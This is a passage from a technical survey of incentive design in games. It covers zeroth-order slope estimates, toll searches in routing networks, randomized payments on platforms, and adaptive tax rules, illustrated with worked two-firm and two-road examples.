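| (−1, 0) | 0.65 | (−4.33, 0) | (−1.00, 0) |
| (0, 1) | 0.45 | (0, 3.00) | (0, −0.33) |
| (0, −1) | 0.65 | (0, −4.33) | (0, −1.00) |

Both columns average to (−1/3, −1/3), the true slope. The factor d compensates for each tax changing in only half of the trials. The one-point estimates are about ten times as long as the true slope and point the wrong way half the time. Subtracting F(p) removes most of this variation but requires a second settled outcome.

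When F is not quadratic, the estimates do not average to the slope of F. They average to the slope of a smoothed objective,

F_δ(p) = average of F(p + δu) over all points u in the unit ball,

and this is the function the designer actually descends. Cui, Shanbhag and Yousefian (2022), in *Complexity guarantees for an implicit smoothing-enabled method for stochastic MPECs*, use smoothing because equilibrium problems often have kinks. (An MPEC is a mathematical program with equilibrium constraints.) In the two-firm game, as both taxes rise together, F climbs at a rate of 2/3 just below a tax of 3 and is flat just above it. F has no slope at exactly 3, but F_δ has one everywhere. If F changes by at most L₀ per unit change in the incentives, F_δ stays within δL₀ of F.

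### How far to perturb

A small δ keeps F_δ close to F, but dividing by δ magnifies every error in the measured costs. Suppose each measurement in the example has noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the designer compares +δ with −δ on firm 1's tax:

| δ | Noise in the slope | Slope without noise | Average extra social cost per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 1.18 | −0.33 | 0.0005 |
| 0.3 | 0.12 | −0.33 | 0.05 |
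| 1.5 | 0.02 | −0.33 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 0.01 | −0.17 | 1.25 |

At δ = 0.03, the noise is more than three times the slope, and the designer would need 100 comparisons to match the accuracy of one at δ = 0.3. At δ = 3, firm 1 reaches its limits of 0 and 2, which halves the estimate. Large perturbations also raise the average social cost, which more than triples in trials at δ = 1.5.

Agents who are still adjusting cause the same kind of error as noise, except that it doesn't average out. Suppose an earlier subsidy has left both firms at 1.1, and they are drifting back to 1 by gradient play with steps of 0.1. The designer tries a tax of +0.03 on firm 1 for one round and then −0.03 for one round. The social costs are 0.646 and 0.604, and the difference is almost entirely due to the drift. The estimated slope is +0.71, so the designer would conclude that it should subsidise firm 1. Holding each tax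 for ten rounds gives −0.23, which has the right sign but is too small in magnitude. Cui and colleagues prove that, in general, the typical error from unsettled agents is at most proportional to d/δ times the agents' distance from equilibrium. To keep the same error bound after halving δ, the designer must therefore wait until the agents are half as far from equilibrium.

A rough calculation shows how noise affects regret. Suppose F is strongly convex, there is one tax, and the designer perturbs it by δ in each of T rounds. The perturbations add about Tδ² to total regret. After T rounds, the error in the estimated slope is about σ/(δ√T), where σ is the noise in one measurement. Near the optimum, the loss per round is proportional to the square of that error, which adds about σ²/δ² over T rounds. The sum Tδ² + σ²/δ² reaches its minimum of 2σ√T when δ² = σ/√T, so the best perturbation shrinks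 only like T^(−1/4) and regret grows like √T.

Shamir proved in 2013 that when each round provides a single noisy value, no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than this √T rate, even one designed for quadratic F with a known curvature.

### Guarantees for strongly monotone games

Cui and colleagues assume that the agents' game is strongly monotone under every incentive, so that F is well defined, and that F changes at a bounded rate. They count the work needed to reach an accuracy ε in two cases. If F is convex, ε is the expected gap between the social cost and its minimum. If not, ε is the average squared slope of F_δ, adjusted for any limits on the incentives. Leaving out constants, their bounds are:

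| Case | Updates of p | Trials | Steps by the agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex, agents fully settled | d²/ε² | d²/ε² | not counted |
| Convex, agents nearly settled | d⁴/ε² | d⁴/ε² | (d⁴/ε²) · log(d²/ε) |
| Non-convex, agents fully settled | d²/ε | d⁴/ε² | not counted |
| Non-convex, agents nearly settled | d²/ε | d⁴/ε² | d⁶/ε³ |

In the convex case, the algorithm shrinks δ and the step size over time, and lets the agents take a number of steps that grows like the logarithm of the round number. The extra waiting therefore adds little to the dependence on ε. The dependence on d increases more, since doubling the number of taxes multiplies the bound on updates by 4 if the agents settle fully and by 16 if they don't.

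In the non-convex case, δ stays fixed and each update averages many random directions. The agents must settle again for every direction, so for a designer dealing with real people, the number of trials matters more than the smaller number of updates. Because ε is a squared slope, reducing the slope from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies the bound on trials by 10,000. The last entry in the table applies when agents respond to average conditions that they know only from samples. If they act after seeing the day's conditions, such as the weather, that entry falls to d⁴/ε² times a logarithm.

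These bounds require evaluating the social cost at p + δv and at p under the same random conditions, as Cui and colleagues do, so that noise common to both cancels when they subtract. A computer model can do this easily by reusing its random numbers. But a city that tries one toll on Monday and another on Tuesday gets different weather, and the effect of that difference on the social cost stays in the estimate, multiplied by d/δ.

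Maheshwari, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Follower Agnostic Learning in Stackelberg Games*, consider a designer who knows nothing about the agents' costs, their possible actions, or the rule by which they adjust. Each update has four steps:

1. Issue p and let the agents adjust for K steps.
2. Issue p + δv and let the agents adjust for K steps.
3. Compute the two-point estimate from the two social costs, although the agents have not quite settled.
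4. Move p against the estimate, and reduce δ and the step size slightly.

They divide the error of the estimate into the bias from smoothing, the randomness of v, and the error from unsettled agents. If F is smooth and the agents' distance from equilibrium shrinks by a factor ρ per step, then the smallest expected squared slope over T updates is at most of order

d/√T + d³ · ρᴷ/(1 − ρᴷ),

up to logarithms. The second term doesn't shrink as T grows. A designer who doesn't wait long enough between observations therefore has no guarantee of getting closer than a certain distance to a zero slope, however many updates it makes.

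To bring the second term down to the size of the first, K must be at least τ_c · (½ log T + 2 log d), where τ_c = 1/|log ρ|. With τ_c = 10, ten tolls and 10,000 updates, K is at least 93 steps per trial, for a total of about 1.9 million steps, or about 5,000 years if drivers adjust once a day. This bound is a worst case and real performance may be far better, but the bound does not show that the method is practical for a road network.

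The analysis also assumes that both trials of an update start from the same state. With a single population of drivers, the second trial has to start where the first one ended. Waiting longer would probably compensate for this, as the drift example suggests, but the theorem doesn't cover this case or allow for noise in the measured social cost.

Maheshwari and colleagues tested the method in a simulation of the Sioux Falls, South Dakota, road network. The planner saw the traffic on each road but not how many people wanted to travel between each of the six pairs of origins and destinations. It minimised total travel time plus a small penalty on high tolls. In 12 runs of 1,000 updates, with only K = 3 steps per trial, the objective always converged to the same value, which they suggest may be the global minimum. The evidence for this is weak because every run started with tolls between 0 and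 0.1, so the runs explored much the same region.

### What a zero slope does not promise

The guarantees for non-convex problems concern reaching a stationary point, where the slope is zero or nearly zero. Cianchi, Sanjab and Grammatico (2026) also aim for a stationary point in *Induced Stackelberg Equilibrium Seeking via Iterative Tikhonov Regularization*, which extends the two-point method to games with several equilibria. The leader's problem in these games is typically non-convex, so a global optimum cannot be guaranteed in general.

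A stationary point can be a poor outcome. In the two-firm game, every point in the flat region where both taxes are above 3 is stationary. A designer who starts with both taxes at 5 will see no change in any trial unless δ is greater than 2.

Maheshwari and colleagues prove that their method doesn't converge to saddle points, where F falls in some directions and rises in others, provided F curves downwards in at least one direction at each saddle point. This result wouldn't help the designer at a tax of 5, which is a local minimum because no nearby tax is better.

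Smoothing weakens the guarantee a little further. Cui and colleagues show that if the slope of F_δ is zero at p, then some weighted average of the slopes of F within a distance of 2δ is also zero, though the slope of F at p itself may not be. The bound of Maheshwari and colleagues applies to the best of the T updates, which the designer can't identify because it never observes the true slopes. None of these non-convex results limits regret, so the designer could incur large regret on the way to a stationary point.

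### Different payments on the same day

Changing everybody's incentive at once mixes the effect of that change with the effects of anything else that changed that day. Wager and Xu (2019) avoid this in *Experimenting in Equilibrium* by giving people slightly different incentives at the same time. Their example is a platform that pays freelance suppliers, such as drivers, for each task. The platform wants the payment p that maximises its profit, but demand varies from day to day for reasons the platform doesn't observe.

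Ordinary experiments can mislead because they change the incentive for only a few people. If a platform offers a few drivers a higher rate, more of them will work, but the increase will be smaller when everyone gets that rate, because more drivers will compete for the same customers and each will get fewer trips. Wager and Xu cite a 1998 study of college subsidies by Heckman, Lochner and Taber, in which ignoring such effects would have made the estimates wrong by a factor of about ten.

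In their method, local experimentation, the platform pays supplier i the amount p + δεᵢ, where a coin toss sets εᵢ to +1 or −1. About half the suppliers get slightly more and half slightly less, so the total number at work barely changes. The platform then regresses each supplier's decision to work on εᵢ. The result, Δ, is the effect of a raise on one supplier when the rest of the market stays as it is. Everyone in the regression faces the same weather and demand, so a bad day for the market isn't mistaken for an effect of the payment.

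The platform still has to work out what would happen if everyone got the raise. If μ is the share of suppliers who choose to work, Wager and Xu show that in a large market

dμ/dp = Δ / (1 + R), with R = (pΔ/μ) · e,

where e is the percentage fall in tasks served per active supplier when demand per active supplier falls by 1%. Suppose p = 20, half the suppliers work, a raise of 1 makes a single supplier 2 percentage points more likely to work, and e = 0.5. Then R = 0.4, and raising everyone's payment by 1 increases participation by about 1.4 points. An experimenter who ignored competition would overestimate the effect by 40%. When demand far exceeds supply, e is close to zero and the correction disappears.

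The correction requires more knowledge than the estimators above. The platform must know how supply and demand determine the number of tasks served, and how its revenue depends on them. After each day, it must observe total demand and who worked. Wager and Xu consider this realistic because a platform can learn the mechanics of its own marketplace much more easily than its participants' preferences. The correction also assumes that suppliers decide according to their expected earnings and ignore their own tiny effect on the market. They must anticipate how busy the market will be, so that it is in equilibrium each day. Finally, one day's conditions must not affect the next.

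In return, experimentation becomes almost free. With n suppliers, the error in Δ is of order 1/(δ√n), so δ can shrink as the market grows, as long as it shrinks more slowly than 1/√n. With a million suppliers and δ = 0.5, the standard error in the example is about 0.001, compared with a Δ of 0.02. Randomising costs at most an amount proportional to δ² per supplier, because suppliers with higher payments are more likely to work, which raises the average payment without increasing the amount of work done.

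If profit is strongly concave in the payment on every kind of day, following these slopes in a large market gives total regret per supplier of order log T over T days, relative to the best fixed payment. Demand need not follow a fixed probability distribution. A platform that changes the payment for everyone and learns from daily profit faces the √T limit however many suppliers it has, because each day's demand affects all of them together. For 10,000 days, √T is 100 and log T is about 9.

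Comparing two payments under identical conditions would also avoid the noise. Wager and Xu consider this implausible in practice because it would require something like two identical cities.

In 1,000 simulations of 200 days each, with starting payments between 10 and 30, local experimentation had an average regret of 0.025 while learning, and its final payment earned 0.0045 less than the best achievable profit. The alternative offered everyone a random payment for a number of days, fitted a curve to the profits and then used the payment with the highest predicted profit. Its lowest average regret while learning was 0.57 and its smallest final shortfall in profit was 0.12, but no single trial length achieved both. The alternative is a fairly crude way to use daily profits, and the simulated market satisfied the model's assumptions, so the gap would probably be smaller in practice.

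Wager and Xu expect the same approach to work for suppliers who dislike risk and for surge pricing, though in those cases they only conjecture the large-market limit it requires. They also describe a case where it seems to fail. A health authority could slightly vary people's chances of vaccination and measure how vaccination affects a person's own risk of infection. To predict the effect of vaccinating more people, it would also need to know how a person's risk falls when fewer others are infected, which it can't learn from this experiment. The two effects can differ, since someone whose body doesn't respond to the vaccine still benefits when other people get it. In the labour market, the two effects are linked because suppliers care only about expected earnings, so their reaction to a higher payment shows how they would react to getting more work.

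## Searching for tolls that produce a chosen traffic flow

A road authority can usually count the traffic on each road, so it sees more than a single measure of performance. It may also want a particular traffic pattern, such as one with less traffic near schools and hospitals. It must then find tolls that make this pattern the equilibrium.

Bhaskar, Ligett and colleagues (2014) study how an authority can find tolls that produce a target traffic flow in *Achieving Target Equilibria in Network Routing Games without Knowing the Latency Functions*. The authority knows the road map, the amount of traffic between each origin and destination, and the target flow. It doesn't know the delay functions, which give the travel time on each road as a function of its traffic. In each query, it sets a toll on every road and sees the resulting equilibrium flow. It aims to reach the target in as few queries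 as possible.

Suitable tolls exist for any target flow without wasteful detours, meaning that rerouting the same trips can't reduce traffic on any road without increasing it on another. The authority could calculate these tolls with a linear program if it knew the travel times at the target flow.

### Two roads

Swamy, in *New Perspectives and Challenges in Routing Games*, gives an example with two parallel roads and ten units of traffic. When a road carries x units, a trip takes x + 2 minutes on the first road and 2x minutes on the second. Without tolls, six units take the first road, four take the second, and every trip takes 8 minutes. Suppose the authority wants four units on the first road and six on the second. Trips would take 6 minutes on the first road and 12 on the second, so a toll equivalent to 6 minutes on the first road would make the two equally attractive.

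An authority that doesn't know the travel times can find this toll by binary search. Only the difference between the two tolls matters, and raising it always moves traffic off the first road. If the authority starts with a range of −32 to 32 for the difference, where a negative value means a toll on the second road, it needs five queries:

| Toll on road 1 | Traffic on road 1 | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
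| 0 | 6 | too low |
| 16 | 0.67 | too high |
| 8 | 3.33 | too high |
| 4 | 4.67 | too low |
| 6 | 4 | correct |

In a larger network, a road may have too much traffic because the toll on an alternative route is too high, not because its own toll is too low.

### How a missed target narrows the search

Bhaskar and colleagues deal with this by searching for the tolls and the delay functions together. Suppose the delay on each road is ax + b, where x is the traffic on that road. Each road then has three unknowns, a, b and the correct toll τ, so a network of m roads has 3m. The authority treats these unknowns as one point in 3m-dimensional space and keeps track of an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, that must contain the point.

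The centre of the ellipsoid is the current guess. The authority charges the guessed tolls on the real roads and stops if the target flow appears. Otherwise, it looks for an inequality that the true point satisfies and the guess violates. It can find one in two ways, both of which use the fact that travellers never take a route when another route for the same trip has a lower combined delay and toll.

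In the first case, the guess is inconsistent with the target. Suppose the authority guesses delays of x and 2x for the two roads, and a toll of 5 on the first. At the target, the first road would cost 4 + 5 = 9 and the second 12, so nobody would use the second. But under the true delays and correct tolls, six units of traffic do use it. The true numbers must therefore satisfy

6a₂ + b₂ + τ₂ ≤ 4a₁ + b₁ + τ₁,

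and the guess does not, since 12 is more than 9.

In the second case, the guess predicts the target but the real traffic does something else. With the same guessed delays and a toll of 8, both roads would cost 12 at the target. When the authority charges this toll, it sees 3.33 units on the first road and 6.67 on the second. Since travellers are using the second road, it can't be the more expensive one:

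6.67a₂ + b₂ ≤ 3.33a₁ + b₁ + 8.

The guessed delays give 13.33 on the left and 11.33 on the right, so the guess must be wrong. The true delays give 13.33 on both sides. This inequality restricts only the delay functions, because the authority already knows which tolls it charged.

Either inequality cuts the ellipsoid through its centre and rules out one half. The authority encloses the other half in the smallest possible ellipsoid and repeats the process with the new centre. Because the new ellipsoid is larger than the half it encloses, progress is slow in high dimensions. By the standard formula, each step shrinks the volume by about 8% for two roads but only 0.17% for 100 roads. Bhaskar and colleagues prove that, if the unknown numbers have a limited number of digits, the authority finds the tolls, or learns that none exist, in a number of queries polynomial in the size of the problem.

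The authority learns "just enough" to impose the target, in Swamy's phrase, and may still have the wrong delay functions when it stops. For example, if a single road connects two towns, all the traffic uses it whatever the toll, so no toll experiment can reveal its delay.

The authority can add any linear restriction on the tolls, such as keeping certain roads free or capping the total toll on a trip. A guess that breaks the restriction gives a cut without a query. The method also works when delays are convex polynomials, provided the authority knows their maximum degree. The equilibrium may then involve irrational numbers, so Bhaskar and colleagues assume that each query returns an approximate one. The number of queries needed to bring every road within 2δ of its target flow grows only as a power of log(1/δ). However, the observed flows must be close enough to equilibrium that the average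 amount by which travellers' combined delay and toll exceeds that of their best route is at most proportional to δ², so making δ ten times smaller makes this limit a hundred times smaller.

### Special cases and a lower bound

The general bound is polynomial, but Bhaskar and colleagues don't give its degree. They get much better bounds for two kinds of network.

The first kind is series-parallel networks, which are built from single roads by repeatedly joining two smaller networks end to end or side by side. Binary search extends to these. For each side-by-side join, the authority keeps one number, the difference in tolls between the two halves. Whenever the traffic misses the target, at least one join has too much traffic on every road in one half and on no road in the other, so the authority knows to raise the overloaded half's toll relative to the other's. There are at most m joins, so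 the search takes about m queries, up to logarithmic factors. The authority only needs to know whether each road is above or below its target, so rough traffic counts are often enough.

The second kind is networks where delays are linear and all traffic has the same origin and destination. As long as the same roads stay in use, the equilibrium flow is a linear function of the tolls. The authority first adjusts the tolls until every road used in the target flow has some traffic, which takes about m² queries. It then adds a small toll to one road at a time and records how all the flows change. These m queries give the matrix of sensitivities, which the authority can use to solve for the correct tolls. In the two-road example, a toll of 0 gives 6 units on the first road and a toll of 3 gives 5, so 4 units require a toll of 6.

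No deterministic method can always succeed with fewer than about m queries. To prove this, Bhaskar and colleagues use m parallel roads, m units of traffic and a target of one unit per road. When empty, the roads take 0, 2, 4 minutes and so on, but the authority doesn't know which road has which time. Putting all the traffic on one road adds only 1 minute to its travel time. The proof uses an imaginary opponent who decides the order of the roads, from fastest to slowest, during the search. After each query, the opponent gives the next-fastest place to the unplaced road with the lowest toll. The remaining roads are slower and have tolls at least as high, so they stay empty and the authority learns nothing about their order. Each query reveals the place of only one road, so the authority needs at least m − 1 queries.

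### Flows alone don't reveal the best flow

An authority that wants to minimise total travel time doesn't know what flow to aim for. Barman, Bhaskar and Swamy (2018), in *Computing Optimal Tolls in Routing Games without Knowing the Latency Functions*, prove that it can't work out the optimal flow from equilibrium flows, however many tolls it tries. They construct two games, each with two routes, that have the same equilibrium under every toll but different optimal flows.

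Observed equilibria don't determine which split of traffic minimizes total delay, because travellers only compare routes. Suppose one unit of traffic splits into x on route 1 and 1 − x on route 2, with delays ℓ₁(x) and ℓ₂(1 − x). Under any given tolls, the delays affect the equilibrium only through their difference, ℓ₁(x) − ℓ₂(1 − x). Adding the same extra delay h(x) to both routes at every split x leaves this difference, and so the equilibrium under any tolls, unchanged. But total delay rises by h(x), since every traveller experiences it. If h depends on x, the split that minimizes total delay can change.

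For example, if the delays are x on route 1 and 3y on route 2, where y = 1 − x, then adding h(x) = 2x to both changes them to 3x and 3y + 2(1 − y) = y + 2. Each delay still rises with its own route's traffic, as it should.

| | First game | Second game |
|---|---|---|
| Delay on route 1 | x | 3x |
| Delay on route 2 | 3y | y + 2 |
| Equilibrium x under a toll τ on route 1 | (3 − τ)/4 | (3 − τ)/4 |
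| Total delay | 4x² − 6x + 3 | 4x² − 4x + 3 |
| Best x | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Best toll | 0 | 1 |

(The formula for the equilibrium holds for tolls between −1 and 3. Beyond these limits, all traffic takes the same route in both games.)

The untolled equilibrium is already optimal in the first game. In the second, its total delay is 2.25, while the minimum is 2. Each round, a toll of τ raises total delay above the optimum by τ²/4 in the first game and (1 − τ)²/4 in the second, and these two amounts always add up to at least 1/8. Since the authority sees the same flows in both games, it can't choose its tolls differently. Therefore, its expected regret after T rounds is at least T/16 in at least one of the games.

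The argument holds only if the amount of traffic is fixed. If travellers could stay at home, extra delay on both routes would lead some of them to do so, and the authority would notice the drop in traffic.

A measurement of total delay removes the ambiguity. With no tolls, it is 0.75 in the first game and 2.25 in the second.

### Searching over flows instead of tolls

Even when the authority can measure total delay, minimising it is difficult because it is generally not convex in the tolls. In the second game, total delay is flat for all tolls above 3, which leave route 1 empty. But as a function of the flow x, total delay is 4x² − 4x + 3, which is convex. In general, if a road's delay ℓ(f) is increasing and convex in its traffic f, its contribution to total delay, f·ℓ(f), is also convex.

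Barman and colleagues therefore search over flows. The authority picks a target flow, uses the ellipsoid method above to find tolls that produce it, and measures the total delay. A standard algorithm for minimising a convex function from its values alone then uses this delay to propose the next target. Each target needs its own search for tolls, and their bound on the number of targets is of order N⁷, up to logarithmic factors, where N is the number of roads times the number of origin-destination pairs. For ten roads and a single pair, N⁷ is ten million.

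Roth and colleagues independently developed a two-layer method of this kind in *Watch and Learn*, with a simpler inner search that doesn't need a formula for the delays. The authority starts with no tolls and updates each one by the rule

new toll = old toll + η · (observed traffic − target traffic),

where η is a step size. It keeps the tolls non-negative and below a fixed overall size, and at the end it uses the average of all the tolls it has charged.

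The rule works because a routing equilibrium solves an optimisation problem. For each road, take the area under the delay function from zero up to the road's traffic, and call the sum of these areas Φ(f). Under tolls τ, the equilibrium is the flow that minimises Φ(f) + τ · f. For a target f̂, define

g(τ) = the minimum over all flows f of Φ(f) + τ · (f − f̂).

This function is concave in τ, and its slope is the observed flow minus the target. The authority can therefore follow the exact slope of g without knowing Φ or using the perturbations that value feedback requires. When the slope is zero, the equilibrium flow equals the target. Following the slope also moves the toll out of the flat region in the second game. At a toll of 5, route 1 is empty, so the toll falls if the target includes any traffic on route 1.

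In Swamy's two-road example with η = 1, the first update raises the toll on the first road from 0 to 2. The toll on the second road would fall below zero, so it stays at 0. The gap between the first road's toll and its correct value of 6 then shrinks by a third with each update. After ten updates, the toll is about 5.9.

The inner search requires every delay function to have a slope of at least σ > 0, which makes Φ strongly convex. For the outer search, the delay functions must also be convex with bounded slopes, so that total delay is convex and doesn't change too abruptly. The outer algorithm needs about m^4.5 targets, or roughly 32,000 for ten roads. Without noise, Roth and colleagues can replace the gradient steps with the ellipsoid method, using the observed excess traffic to make the cuts. To come within ε of a given target flow, or within α of the lowest total delay, the numbers of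 queries are as follows, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors:

| Inner search | Given target | Best flow |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient steps | m³/(ε⁴σ²) | m^11.5/α⁴ |
| Ellipsoid, without noise | m² | m^6.5 |

The fourth power of ε appears because a flow error of ε corresponds to an error of about σε² in g, and gradient steps need a number of rounds proportional to one over the square of the error in g.

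The gradient version is slower in theory, but it can recover from mistakes. In the two-road example, a toll of 5.9 puts 4.03 units on the first road. If the authority miscounts this as 3.97 and is using binary search, it will conclude that the toll is too high and rule out all higher values, including the correct 6. The same error in a gradient step lowers the toll by 0.03, and later steps correct this. Roth and colleagues prove that the gradient version also works when travellers choose routes that are only approximately the cheapest, as long as the authority doesn't demand more accuracy than the travellers' mistakes allow.

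The method also applies outside traffic if the follower's payoff is strongly concave in its own action and linear in the incentive, and the leader's payoff is concave as a function of the follower's action. A seller's profit can be concave in the quantities bought even if it isn't concave in prices. A buyer with valuation v buys the bundle x when the prices equal the slopes of v at x, so revenue is x · ∇v(x). If multiplying all quantities by s multiplies the buyer's valuation by sᵏ, then revenue equals k·v(x), by Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions, and is concave whenever v is. In the earlier example with v = √x, k is 1/2 and revenue is √x/2.

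Roth and colleagues leave open what happens if a different buyer, drawn from an unknown distribution, arrives each round. Even if every buyer has a concave valuation, their average purchase need not maximise any well-behaved utility function, so the inner search may have no function like g to maximise.

### Who pays for the search

A query bound limits how many tolls an authority tries, but not how bad they are. This is reasonable if the queries go to a traffic simulator, which Bhaskar and colleagues mention as one possibility, but on real roads every bad toll harms travellers. In the binary search above, the second query sets a toll of 16, which pushes nearly all traffic onto the second road and raises total travel time from 80 to 176.

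A method that needs fewer queries to reach the target can still have higher regret. The binary search reaches the target exactly on its fifth query, while the gradient rule only approaches it. But if the loss in each round is the squared gap between the traffic on the first road and its target, the total loss is 16 for the binary search and 7.2 for the gradient rule, even if the gradient rule runs forever.

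An authority can turn a query bound into a regret bound by searching first and then keeping the final tolls. With the gradient version of the two-layer method, the search adds regret proportional to 1/α⁴, and the remaining error adds αT over T rounds. The sum is smallest when α is about T^(−1/5), which gives regret of order T^(4/5). This is much worse than the √T rate achievable in simpler problems. Without noise, the ellipsoid version gives regret that grows only as a power of log T, but multiplied by m^6.5.

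Query counts also leave out settling time, which may be long in an ellipsoid search because successive guesses can be far apart.

Swamy lists some of these issues as open problems. An authority might have a fixed number of queries, or a budget if each query has a cost, and want the flow to get steadily closer to the target. The polynomial bounds don't ensure this because they apply only to the final tolls. Later work on online tolling changes the tolls a little in every round to bound regret directly.

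## Adjusting incentives a little each round from observed behaviour

A designer who sees how agents behave can start with a reasonable guess at the right incentives and correct it a little every round, charging more for whatever agents do too much of and less for whatever they do too little of. These rules use the observed actions directly, without estimating the agents' costs. Many also work when the agents don't have time to reach equilibrium between corrections.

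### Following the social gradient

To follow the slope of F, the designer would need the matrix of sensitivities Dx\*, which depends on the agents' private costs. Vasileiou and colleagues leave this matrix out. In their social-gradient method, the designer sets

new p = p + β · ∇Φ(x),

where β is a step size. Each agent's tax rises in proportion to the marginal social cost of its action, and falls if that marginal cost is negative.

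In the two-firm game, the marginal social cost of firm i's use is 2(xᵢ − 0.5). Suppose the taxes start at zero, β is 0.75, and the firms settle after every correction:

| Round | Tax on each firm | Use by each firm | Marginal social cost | Social cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 1.125 | 0.625 | 0.25 | 0.031 |
| 4 | 1.3125 | 0.5625 | 0.125 | 0.008 |

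The distance from the correct tax of 1.5 halves each round, so the social cost falls to a quarter of its previous value.

The method lowers the social cost whatever the private costs are. To see why, write g for ∇Φ at the current equilibrium. Raising the taxes by a small amount εg changes the actions by about ε·Dx\*g, which changes the social cost by about ε·gᵀDx\*g. This number has to be negative. Away from the limits on actions, Dx\* is −DG⁻¹, where DG is the matrix of changes in marginal costs. If v = DG⁻¹g, then g = DG·v, and so

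gᵀDx\*g = −gᵀv = −vᵀDG·v ≤ −μ‖v‖².

The last step applies strong monotonicity to a small change in actions. In matrix terms, the symmetric part of Dx\* (the average of the matrix and its transpose) is negative definite. The private costs affect how fast the social cost falls, but they can't make it rise. Progress stops only when g is zero, and since Φ is strongly convex, that happens only at the best outcome. This argument doesn't need F to be convex, although the guarantees for methods that follow F's slope to the best incentive do.

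The social gradient can point in quite a different direction from the steepest descent of F. With taxes of 0.5 and 1, the firms settle at (1, 0.5), so firm 2 is already at its target. The social gradient raises only firm 1's tax, whereas steepest descent would also lower firm 2's, even though it is already below its final value of 1.5.

The argument holds only if the steps are small enough, and how small depends on the firms' private costs. In this game, any step β below 1 works. Above 1, each correction to the difference between the two taxes overshoots by more than the original error. The step of 0.75 happens to be the best, but a designer would need to know the firms' costs to work that out.

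### The safe region

Vasileiou and colleagues prove convergence for strongly monotone games with smooth costs, when Φ is strongly convex and the best outcome lies away from the limits on actions. The designer must also start at an equilibrium with a lower social cost than any outcome where some agent is at a limit. The social cost only falls from there, so no agent can reach a limit later.

This condition can be strict. In the two-firm game, the lowest social cost of any outcome at a limit is 0.25, with one firm at 0 and the other at 0.5. The untaxed outcome has a social cost of 0.5, so the theorem covers every round in the table except the first. The method can even work from the flat part of F. At a tax of 5, neither firm uses the facility and the marginal social cost is −1, so the tax falls by 0.75 a round. After three rounds it is 2.75 and the firms start using the facility again.

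If the agents are still adjusting, the social cost may rise temporarily, and the designer needs another way to stay in the safe region. Vasileiou and colleagues assume that the designer knows such a region in advance and skips any update that would leave it. They prove that the incentives still converge despite the skipped updates. But the region depends on the agents' private costs, so in practice the designer would need a cautious estimate of it from another source. They call the assumption a necessary compromise and suggest that future methods could start with a small region and expand it step by step.

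The simulations used a five-player network game with 100 random starting points and a game between two coupled oscillators. The incentives converged with three learning rules for the agents. In both games, the social cost was half the squared distance from a target, so the designer knew exactly what each agent should do. The paper does not prove a rate of convergence.

### Charging agents for their externality

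Maheshwari, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Incentive Design with Learning Agents*, use a different correction. An agent's externality is the part of its action's marginal social cost that the agent doesn't already bear:

e(x) = ∇Φ(x) − G(x),

where G(x) is the list of untaxed marginal costs. In each round, the designer moves the taxes part of the way towards the current externalities:

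new p = (1 − β) · p + β · e(x).

If the taxes stop changing and the agents have settled, p equals e(x\*), so G(x\*) + p = ∇Φ(x\*). Every agent's marginal cost, including the tax, then equals the marginal social cost. The equilibrium conditions become the conditions for minimising Φ, and since Φ is strictly convex, only the best outcome satisfies them. Maheshwari and colleagues prove that there is exactly one such set of taxes if the equilibrium is always unique and changes continuously with the taxes.

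When the agents have settled away from their limits, G(x\*) is −p, so the externality is ∇Φ + p and the externality rule's update becomes p + β∇Φ, the same as the social gradient update. The externality rule would therefore produce the same taxes as in the table above. The two rules differ in three situations.

The first is when agents are at their limits. At a tax of 5 in the two-firm game, the externality is −1 + 3 = 2, and one update with β = 0.75 lowers the tax to 2.75. The social gradient needs three rounds to do the same. The externality rule also works when the best outcome is at a limit. If the social cost were (x₁ + 0.1)² + (x₂ + 0.1)², the best use would be zero and the marginal social cost there would be 0.2. The social gradient would then raise the taxes by 0.15 a round forever, whereas the externality rule would bring them to 3.2.

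The second is when agents are slow to react. Suppose the firms stay at (1, 1) for ten rounds before responding to any tax. The social gradient adds 0.75 to the tax every round, bringing it to 7.5. Under the other rule, the tax never exceeds 1 because the externality at (1, 1) is 1.

The third is what the designer must know. To compute an externality, the designer generally needs each agent's marginal cost at the current actions. This is less information than the second derivatives that the exact slope of F requires, but it is still private. In an electricity market, for example, the private part cancels if each household's cost depends only on its own consumption and the social cost is the sum of all households' costs plus a public cost, such as that of generation. The externality is then just the marginal public cost, and the social gradient ∇Φ is harder to compute because it includes the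 households' own marginal costs. If Φ is instead the distance from a known target, the social gradient is easier to compute than the externality.

The taxes are optimal at the fixed point, but the designer isn't guaranteed to reach it. Maheshwari and colleagues prove convergence from any starting point for quadratic games on networks when the matrix of effects between agents is symmetric positive definite, actions are unbounded, and the social cost is the squared distance from a target. An earlier version, *Inducing Social Optimality in Games via Adaptive Incentive Design* (Maheshwari, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2022), also applies the rule to firms that compete by choosing how much to produce.

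### Correcting incentives before the agents have settled

In a two-timescale method, the designer corrects the incentives every round, in steps small enough for the agents to keep up. If the designer uses the social gradient with step size β, the equilibrium moves by at most β‖∇Φ‖/μ per round, while the agents close roughly 1/τ_c of their distance to it. These two movements balance when the distance is about τ_c · β‖∇Φ‖/μ. A smaller β therefore reduces this distance, and once it is small enough, the observed marginal social cost is close enough to its equilibrium value for the correction to help.

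The two-firm game shows what happens when β is too large. Suppose the firms follow gradient play with steps of 0.1, and the designer applies the social gradient every round without waiting. Away from the limits, the errors change in the long run as follows:

| Designer's step β | Error in the average tax, per round | Error in the difference between taxes, per round |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.7% | −2.8% |
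| 0.1 | −10% | −4.1% |
| 0.5 | −11% | no change |
| 0.75 | −8% | +2.5% |

The step of 0.75 was the best when the firms settled fully between corrections, but when the designer corrects every round, it makes any difference between the two taxes grow. A designer who starts with equal taxes on identical firms wouldn't notice this until a disturbance affected one firm more than the other. With β = 0.1, the slower error halves in about 17 rounds. Halving it would take about 28 rounds if the designer used a step of 0.75 and waited until the firms were within 5% of equilibrium before each correction. Correcting every round can therefore be faster than waiting, if the designer chooses a suitable step.

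Because a designer usually can't calculate a suitable step, the convergence theorems let the steps shrink over time. If the agents' step in round k is aₖ and the designer's is βₖ, Vasileiou and colleagues and Maheshwari and colleagues both require that:

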